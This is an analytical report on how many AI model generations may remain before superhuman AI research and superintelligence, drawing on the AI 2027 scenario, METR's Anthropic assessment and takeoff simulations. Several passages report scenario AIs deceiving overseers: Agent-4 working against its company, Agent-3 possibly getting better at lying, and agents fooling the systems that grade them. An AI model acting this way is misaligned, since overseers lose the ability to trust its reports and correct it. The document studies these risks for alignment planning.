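In an interview summarized in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to reshape the software industry quickly in 2023, and had underestimated how long companies and people take to change their habits. He said he still handles his own email by copying and pasting, although he has OpenAI's agent to do it for him.

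Altman has been better at predicting what AI would be able to do. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that year's progress in mathematics confirmed this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw that progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". So it makes sense to discount leaders' dates less when the milestone is an ability, such as SAR, than when it depends on the rest of the economy.

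### Allowing for lateness

Todd found that events leaders said were "six months" away tended to take six to eighteen months. This pattern could extend to longer forecasts in two ways. An event might arrive up to a year late however distant the date, or take up to three times as long as the leader said. The table shows the results at a six-month spacing, with each delay measured from the month of the statement and September 2026 used for OpenAI's goal.

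| Statement | N as stated | Up to a year late | Up to three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: AGI | 3–5 | 3–7 | 3–17 |
| OpenAI: autonomous AI researcher | 2 | 2–4 | 2–8 |
| Legg: 65% chance of Minimal AGI | At most 2 | At most 4 | At most 6 |

Allowing an extra year seems the more sensible correction. Todd looked at only 18 months of progress, so nobody has tested the threefold rule on forecasts of two or three years. The rule would extend Hassabis's range to October 2035, yet he has moved his estimates to earlier dates this year. The threefold figures are still a useful warning, because a milestone as demanding as his could need some ability that today's methods do not produce.

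Neither correction raises the low end of a range, because some events that leaders predicted arrived on time. An alignment plan that needs to learn from three model generations would still fail at the early end of Hassabis's range.

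## How many generations do published scenarios contain?

AI scenarios are detailed stories about how the technology might develop, including the models that appear along the way. Each model usually has a name and a month, so we can count the generations without assuming how far apart they are.

### From Agent-0 to Agent-5

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps to build the next. *AI 2027* expresses this help as a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

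The compute figure for Agent-2 comes from the online discussion of *AI 2027*, where one of the authors gives it for an early version.

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Progress multiplier | Months since the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Public by late 2025 | 10²⁷ | – | – |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 | – |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 10²⁸ in late 2026 | 3 | 14 |
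| Agent-3 | March 2027 | – | 4, then 10 by June and 25 by August | 2 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | – | 50 | 6 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | – | – | 2 |

Agent-1 codes well but needs close management. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist's. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress is still only four times faster at first, because coding is just one part of research. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and Agent-5 is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

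AI 2027 predates the definition of the Automated Coder (AC) and uses a somewhat harder milestone, the "superhuman coder". Agent-3 clearly meets both. Agent-2 may already be an AC, since the scenario later calls it OpenBrain's "automated coder from January".

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Model that reaches it | Earlier models, from Agent-0 | N from 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | January or March 2027 | Agent-2 or Agent-3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
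| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | August or September 2027 | Agent-4 | 4 | 3 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Agent-5 | 5 | 4 |

The first gap between models is 14 months, and the next three, all in 2027, are 2, 6 and 2 months. The 2027 gaps average 3.3 months, close to the shortest of the standard spacings.

The later steps are also much bigger. If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress between Agent-1 and Agent-2, six months' worth between Agent-2 and Agent-3, nearly five years' worth between Agent-3 and Agent-4, and more than eight years' worth between Agent-4 and Agent-5. The alignment team has two months to prepare for the step to Agent-5, the largest in the story.

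### Agent-2 and the mini models

OpenBrain never finishes training Agent-2. It updates the model's weights every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. That makes about 60 versions of Agent-2 between mid-January and mid-March.

As with any continuously trained system, it is more useful to count rounds of testing and correction. In the earlier illustration, testing and correction alone took ten weeks, longer than the gap before Agent-3 or Agent-5. Only the six months between Agent-3 and Agent-4 leave room for a full round. OpenBrain's safety team spends months testing Agent-3 but can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying.

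The count of base models is lower still, with one or two new ones in the story after December 2026, compared with four new names. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and differs from it only in post-training, because OpenBrain decides in June 2027 not to start any new giant training runs. Agent-4 then produces Agent-5 largely by rewriting its own network as readable code, a process that doesn't fit any definition of a generation based on pretraining.

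The count excludes Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini, which cost a tenth as much to use as the full models and don't advance the frontier. But Agent-3-mini is the only new OpenBrain model that outside researchers can study between December 2026 and SAR, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to itself. Researchers inside OpenBrain have three new models over the same period. Agent-3-mini comes out in July 2027, and outside evaluators get it a week earlier.

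### The racing and slowdown endings

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and to slow down in the other.

| | Racing ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Models after Agent-4 | Agent-5 (November 2027) | Safer-1 (October 2027), Safer-2 (January 2028), Safer-3 (February 2028), Safer-4 (April 2028) |
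| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| New names | 1 | 4 |
| Average gap between names | 2 months | 1.75 months |

If every named model counts as a generation, the slowdown adds three generations but no time per generation. Safer-1, however, is deliberately less capable than Agent-4, with a multiplier of 20 when Agent-4's has reached 70. Safer-3, at 200, is the first to clearly overtake Agent-4. Counting only models more capable than everything before them leaves two generations after Agent-4, an average of 3.5 months apart, so the slowdown adds one generation and lengthens the time for each.

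The formula for N assumes that each model is better than the last, but a company can also gain extra rehearsals by returning to a weaker design that it understands. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes Safer-1 reason in plain English so that researchers can read its plans. According to a footnote, they train many other misaligned models on the way to Safer-2 and learn from each by reading its reasoning. These unnamed models bring the number of useful cycles well above four.

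The extra cycles still don't remove the hardest step. By Safer-4, AI systems have written most of the safety tests, and the human team knows it will get only one attempt.

### How events compare with the scenario

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions so that they could be checked later. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* considers this a worse measure.

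A uniformly slower pace would lengthen the gaps between models without changing the number of models. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the ten months from Agent-2 to Agent-5 would become a little over 13, and the average gap would grow from 3.3 months to 4.4.

In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to roughly 70–90%. They thought their chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had turned out very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate. It was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind, but it also described China's government merging the country's AI research in mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign of that.

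Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, and judged this to be five months ahead of the scenario.

Both judgements can be right, because AI can be behind schedule overall and still be speeding up research more than expected. The August figure describes how far AI had come since April 2025, averaged over many measures, while the November figure describes how much AI is now speeding up research.

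That doesn't fully explain the change, however. The August comparison also included an estimate of AI's effect on research speed, which was much further behind the scenario than most of the other measures. That estimate was revised sharply upwards within three months because of METR's report. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, or if Anthropic is unusual, the five-month lead could disappear.

### Which Agent matches today's models?

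The match depends on the measure:

| Measure | Closest date in the scenario | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress, if the August pace has continued | June to October 2026 | Later versions of Agent-1 |
| AI-driven acceleration, as the authors convert it | April 2027 | Agent-3 |
| AI-driven acceleration, by a simpler conversion | About January 2027 | Between Agent-1 and Agent-2 |
| Research taste | After January 2027 | Above Agent-2 |
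| Known training compute | Before late 2025 | Below Agent-0 |

The simpler conversion uses the scenario's rule that half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from compute. AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, so a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress (*m* + 1) / 2 times as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7 then corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4, which is between Agent-1's 2 and Agent-2's 3. This conversion gives a lead of about two months instead of five, so the result depends heavily on the conversion method.

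The entry for research taste comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the runs that match METR's estimate, the best AI of September 2026 usually has the research taste of a median researcher, while Agent-2 is at the 25th percentile.

Compute is the worst guide to how far along we are in the scenario, because AI 2027 projected that companies would need far more of it than they did. Even Grok 4 used only about half as much compute as Agent-0, and the run that Nesov expects Anthropic to start in January would barely exceed Agent-0.

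Agent-2 is probably the best match for the models of December 2026. The evidence for Agent-3 comes mainly from one measure at one company, and the case for Agent-1 depends on progress not having sped up since August. If today's best models correspond to Agent-2, two generations remain until SAR and three until superintelligence. The counts are three and four if they correspond to Agent-1, and one and two if they correspond to Agent-3.

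### A deal that delays superintelligence to 2040

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) describes Plan A, its proposal for what governments should do. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The deal is a recommendation, but the effects that follow are intended as predictions.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably by restricting data centres to running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. The deal also bans rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Dozens of companies around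 the world catch up with the leaders.

From the end of 2029, superintelligence would be at most 12 months away without the deal and 132 months away with it. At a six-month spacing, that is roughly 2 generations without the deal and 22 with it. If the pause lasted two years, a length chosen only for illustration, 18 generations would remain. If longer testing then doubled the spacing to a year, there would be 9. The count would fall back to 2 only if the spacing exceeded three years. Plan A could therefore give researchers both more generations and more time with each, while the shorter waiting periods discussed earlier may not do both.

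Publishing the methods would also help companies learn more from each other's models. Outsiders could see how a rival trained its model and which alignment techniques it used, so dozens of companies could learn from one company's mistake.

The count to transformative AI would be much lower than to superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s in this scenario. The time from the end of 2029 to mid-2035, minus the same two-year pause, is enough for 7 generations spaced six months apart.

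The plan is vulnerable to secret projects, and the risk that one of them builds superintelligence grows as the pause gets longer. If one succeeded, its developers might be the only people who had learned from the models before it. The deal could also come too late, because the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, two years before the governments in the scenario reach agreement.

### A scenario in which progress stalls

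*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario called "Plateau" that has no arrival date because AI never becomes generally intelligent. Developers run short of useful data, AI agents learn to fool the systems that grade them instead of mastering their tasks, and American investment stalls. By 2027, developers have turned to smaller, cheaper models that people can run locally. AI remains useful for narrow purposes.

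In this scenario, companies stop building ever larger models because they can no longer raise the money or make the models much better, not because a law or treaty restricts training. They may still release a new model every few months, so a count of releases would keep rising while a count of capability gains stayed near zero. N has no value for AGI because no model ever reaches it.

The scenario's description of 2026, in which models still fail at basic reasoning, is already out of date. Progress could still stall later, but the main evidence for a stall would be a series of new models with very little gain in capability, and this year's results suggest the opposite.

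### Why authors' choices affect the count

*AI 2027* bases its dates on separate forecasts of when AI will reach each milestone. Those forecasts don't specify how many models to name, so the scenario uses a number that suits its story. China steals Agent-2, Agent-3 automates coding, and Agent-4 turns against the company. If the scenario named one fewer model, two of these events would involve the same model, and the forecast would be no different.

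The Agent names correspond only loosely to real releases. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps updating Agent-1 during 2026 but releases no full-sized successor. OpenAI released six frontier models under new names between January and November of that year, but moved up only one whole version number. An Agent in 2026 was therefore more like a whole version number than a single release, but the Agents of 2027 come about as close together as ordinary releases.

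Convenience also influenced the dates. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Moving the story a year later with the same six names would have given each generation more time.

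The count also depends on how many companies a scenario includes. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) retells the story with two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. If each rival builds its own version of every Agent, three times as many frontier models appear by the same date, but no company gets more generations to practice on.

The endings involve more choice than the earlier chapters. AI 2027 first developed the racing ending as what seemed the most plausible course, then developed the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending needed a series of models that could plausibly lead to that result, so its four Safer models aren't evidence that four would be enough. CFG relied less on any one story by consulting experts and systematically combining different assumptions to produce five scenarios. These cover a wider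 range of futures but have no probabilities, so they can't show which count is most likely.

*AI 2027* says the rise from near-expert research engineering to superintelligence, which takes a year in its scenario, could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between 2.4 months and five years. If a new model arrived every three months, that period could include anywhere from zero to 20 new models, compared with the four named in the scenario.

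## How does AI doing AI research change the conversion?

The formula for N assumes a constant spacing between generations, but the spacing will change if AI speeds up AI development. In *AI 2027*, the spacing falls from 14 months to an average of 3.3 months once each model helps to build the next. Faster development also brings the milestone closer, so the number of generations before it can fall, rise or stay the same.

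Suppose a milestone is 30 points above today's best model on a capability index. Progress has been 15 points a year, and a developer finishes a generation every six months. At that pace, the milestone is 24 months and four generations away, with each generation gaining 7.5 points. If AI doubles the speed of progress to 30 points a year, the milestone is only 12 months away, and the number of generations left depends on how often the developer finishes one.

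| | Months to the milestone | Spacing in months | N | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 24 | 6 | 4 | 7.5 points |
| Each generation gains as much as before | 12 | 3 | 4 | 7.5 points |
| Generations keep their old spacing | 12 | 6 | 2 | 15 points |
| Spacing shrinks more than the time to the milestone | 12 | 2 | 6 | 5 points |

If progress becomes *g* times as fast and generations come *h* times as often, then before rounding

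**new count = old count × h / g**

If a generation is defined as a fixed capability gain, *h* equals *g*, so the count can't change. Researchers still get four generations, but only three months with each. If releases keep their old spacing, researchers have as long as before to study each model, but they get half as many models and each step is twice as large. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worries that these larger jumps could take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

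The six smaller steps in the last row are two months apart, which is less than the ten weeks that the earlier illustration allowed for testing and correction alone. Unless testing and correction speed up too, a developer will start training some models before it has learned from the previous ones, so this row may be worse for alignment than it looks.

Recent releases fall between the second and third rows. The median gap between frontier releases was 2.8 months since 2023, and 2.1 months at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so *h* is about 1.3. If *g* is 2, a count based on the old pace should be about a third lower.

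Forecasts made since METR's November report already allow for faster progress, so dividing their dates by *g* would count the speedup twice. But anyone who combines such a date with the 2023–2025 spacing between generations is assuming that the spacing won't change, and should also expect a larger step from each generation to the next.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for the value of *g* comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

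Anthropic gave METR internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR calls this access unprecedented in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

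METR found that Anthropic's capability scores (AECI) have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

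METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In the worked example, if generations still arrive six months apart, three generations remain at 1.3 times the earlier speed and one remains at 3 times.

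METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where redactions affected them. But it warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers are very unsure how to combine it.

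The estimate of twice the historical speed is more credible than the 80% because the published scores support it. The few staff quotations left after redaction don't settle the cause of the speedup. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only a label indicating that it is not AI.

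### What a 1.7-fold acceleration requires

Two simple calculations give roughly the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI based on METR's figures. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.8. If AI supplies 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

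1. Methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, because AI doesn't speed up the growth of training compute. The half-and-half rule from *AI 2027* gives three times, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. If both matter equally, speeding up the researchers by a factor of *x* speeds up the discovery of new methods by only √*x*. The researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast.
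3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the factor may have reached about 10.

Anthropic staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as fast, which is close to her figure. But people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and squaring in the second step magnifies any error. For the 1.7-fold acceleration, squaring the earlier multiplier of 2.4 gives researchers a multiplier of nearly 6.

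The third step matters most for counts. The doubled speed isn't necessarily permanent, because progress will slow again if AI stops becoming more helpful. If AI keeps becoming more helpful, progress could keep accelerating, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The worked example falls between these two cases, since it assumes that speed doubles once and then holds steady.

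### Two other explanations

nostalgebraist's explanation is that reinforcement learning gave Anthropic in late 2025 the gain it had given OpenAI in 2024. In the earlier break, the yearly rise on Epoch AI's index went from about 8 points to about 15, and coding agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them with it. If the whole industry had first doubled its speed through reinforcement learning and then doubled it again through AI assistance, it should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have had one doubling. The break at Anthropic also appears in the public index, so it doesn't depend on the company's own figures.

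METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress is still fast a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. nostalgebraist's explanation also remains possible because of the kind of tests used. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found the 2024 acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR's estimate likewise covers well-specified tasks.

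If the speed-up is a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, progress should continue at a faster but steady rate, and the ordinary formula would work with an updated spacing. If AI is driving the speed-up, progress should keep getting faster, and any constant spacing will soon be out of date. The latest scores slightly favor the second explanation. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included recent unreleased models. That change is small given the uncertainty, and a few more models could reverse it.

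dprkay's mixture of a jump at Mythos Preview and a slope about 1.6 times as steep rests partly on how much better that model was than Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz replies that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting acceleration, but the unreleased ones don't. That still leaves the mixture possible.

dprkay acknowledges that timing is a problem for the mixture. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to get their discoveries into a finished product, which takes perhaps three to six months longer for pretraining than for post-training. So Mythos could hardly have sped up progress in the month it appeared. If the new slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, it is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old speed for much of 2026 and only recently reached METR's figure of two.

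These differences matter little for a count over the next year or so. The milestone in the worked example is 14.7 months away at 1.63 times the old speed and 12 months away at twice the old speed. Either way, two generations remain at the old spacing. The jump matters more, because if part of last year's gain came from moving to a larger class of model, Anthropic can't repeat that part without introducing a still larger class.

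### After full automation

Once AI can do all AI research, progress may be faster than even forecasts that allow for today's acceleration. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, simulates what happens next. It assumes that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no additional compute, so all further progress comes from better software, including algorithms, data and post-training.

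The result depends mainly on three quantities:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software improves 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Software had recently been doubling in quality every three months, so at the median the next doubling takes 11 days.
- **The returns to research**, *r*. Better software means more and better AI researchers, but new ideas also become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The median is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.
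- **The distance to the limit.** Software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches a ceiling.

After each doubling, the simulation calculates how long the next one will take:

**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))**

Here *p* measures how well many researchers can work in parallel. With an illustrative *p* of 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last when *r* is 1.2, and about 5% more when *r* is 0.8. As software nears its limit, *r* falls and progress slows.

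The table converts the results into tenfold generations. It uses Forethought's assumption that effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, so a year of ordinary progress is one generation.

| Progress after full automation | Tenfold generations | Chance within a year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 3 | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 10 | About 20% | About 10% |

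The thirtyfold growth rate used earlier in this report would give 4 and 14 generations instead of 3 and 10. Because software can improve only so far, there could be only 6 to 16 tenfold generations after full automation without more compute or a new approach to AI, however fast they came.

Forethought treats the exact numbers as guesswork. It also assumes that nobody pauses to understand or test the new systems, so the numbers measure the size of the steps researchers would face, not how many chances they would have to learn.

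The main uncertainty is whether compute for experiments would limit progress. Millions of AIs doing research might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by only 40%, which suggests that chips are not a tight limit. But they were imagining less compute for the same number of people, rather than the same compute shared by a vastly larger workforce.

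Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The report doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also doesn't show what would happen to methods that work only in ever larger training runs if the runs stopped growing. Davidson therefore made a large change to his forecast of when AI research will be automated, but only a moderate one to his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. He is less confident than the AI Futures Project that this acceleration will continue.

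### The time it takes to train the next model

Simulations of this kind usually let each improvement take effect immediately. But a company that finds a better pretraining method has to train a new model before it benefits. Until then, the AI systems doing the research are no more capable than before, even if they have discovered many improvements.

Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the *generation time*. It matches the spacing S if each model helps to make the next. It isn't the same as the time capability takes to double:

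**doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per generation)**

If each generation takes one month and doubles capability, capability grows at the same rate as if each took two months and quadrupled it. A chart of capability therefore doesn't show whether progress came from many small generations or a few large ones, so a measured speed-up doesn't determine the number of generations. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade.

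When spacing varies, the count is the largest N for which

**T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N ≤ D**

where T₁ is the time the next generation takes, T₂ the time for the one after it, and so on. If no generation can take less than T_min, N can't exceed D / T_min, however intelligent the models become. Ord proves that capability can go to infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the sum of all the T's to stay finite. Larger gains per generation can't make up for a loop that has stopped getting shorter.

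Suppose the next generation takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds eight, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into eight months. If training can't take less than a month, the sequence becomes 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and only eight generations fit into a year. A two-month minimum would reduce that to five.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops are extremely short, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organizes its own work, but each improves only a small part of the process and would probably soon stop producing gains. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing new equipment for making chips can take decades. He describes a plausible sequence in which progress speeds up while AI shortens the loop, continues at a faster but steady exponential rate once the loop can't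 get shorter, and then levels off. During the steady phase, the original formula for N would work again, with a much smaller S.

The AI Futures Project ignored retraining time until August 2026, when it began to simulate the leading model's training run. The change made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. To see why, suppose AI already makes progress three times as fast as normal, and each year's worth of normal progress doubles that speed, but only once a new model incorporates it.

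| A new model incorporates the latest progress | Progress after four months |
|---|---|
| Continuously | 1.7 years' worth |
| Every month | 1.4 years' worth |
| Every two months | 1.2 years' worth |
| Every four months | 1.0 year's worth |

With continuous updating, progress would become infinite in just under six months, while four-month training runs would produce 11 years' worth of progress in a year. The example favours the longer runs because it lets a finished model include discoveries made during its training, which usually have to wait for the next run.

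The forecasters suspect they have left out other delays of the same kind, so Halstead gave a 25% chance that some unknown series of steps would make the takeoff last at least six months.

### How many generations fit into a one-year takeoff?

If each generation helps to develop the next, the training runs have to happen one after another. The maximum number of generations in a 12-month takeoff is then 12 divided by the length of a run in months, rounded down. The fourth column adds ten weeks for testing and correction after every run, as in the earlier illustration. The last two columns divide the progress in Forethought's simulation among the generations in the second column.

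| Length of a run | Most generations | Generations before the last | Most generations with testing and correction | Average step, 3 years' progress | Average step, 10 years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 11 | 3 | 1.8× | 6.8× |
| 2 months | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3.2× | 46× |
| 4 months | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10× | About 2,200× |

According to the estimates gw cites, the four-month row is closest to current practice. With three-month runs, four generations would fit, or two if each is tested and corrected. Waiting periods before a company can use a new model for research would lengthen the loop, as testing does.

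AI could shorten training runs. If new methods made training 16 times as efficient, a company could repeat a four-month run on the same chips and get a model with 16 times the effective compute, or train for one month and get a model with four times as much. The shorter run yields a smaller improvement but makes a better model available for research three months earlier, so a company in a hurry may well prefer it. Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which companies retrain from scratch and spend part of their software progress on faster runs, and its broad conclusions didn't change.

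Parallel training runs could produce more models than the table allows, but if two models start training on the same day, neither can be designed to avoid faults found in the other.

The table also doesn't limit what a company can do by post-training an existing base model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain turns Agent-3 into Agent-4 this way. The most important step of a takeoff could therefore come between two pretraining runs.
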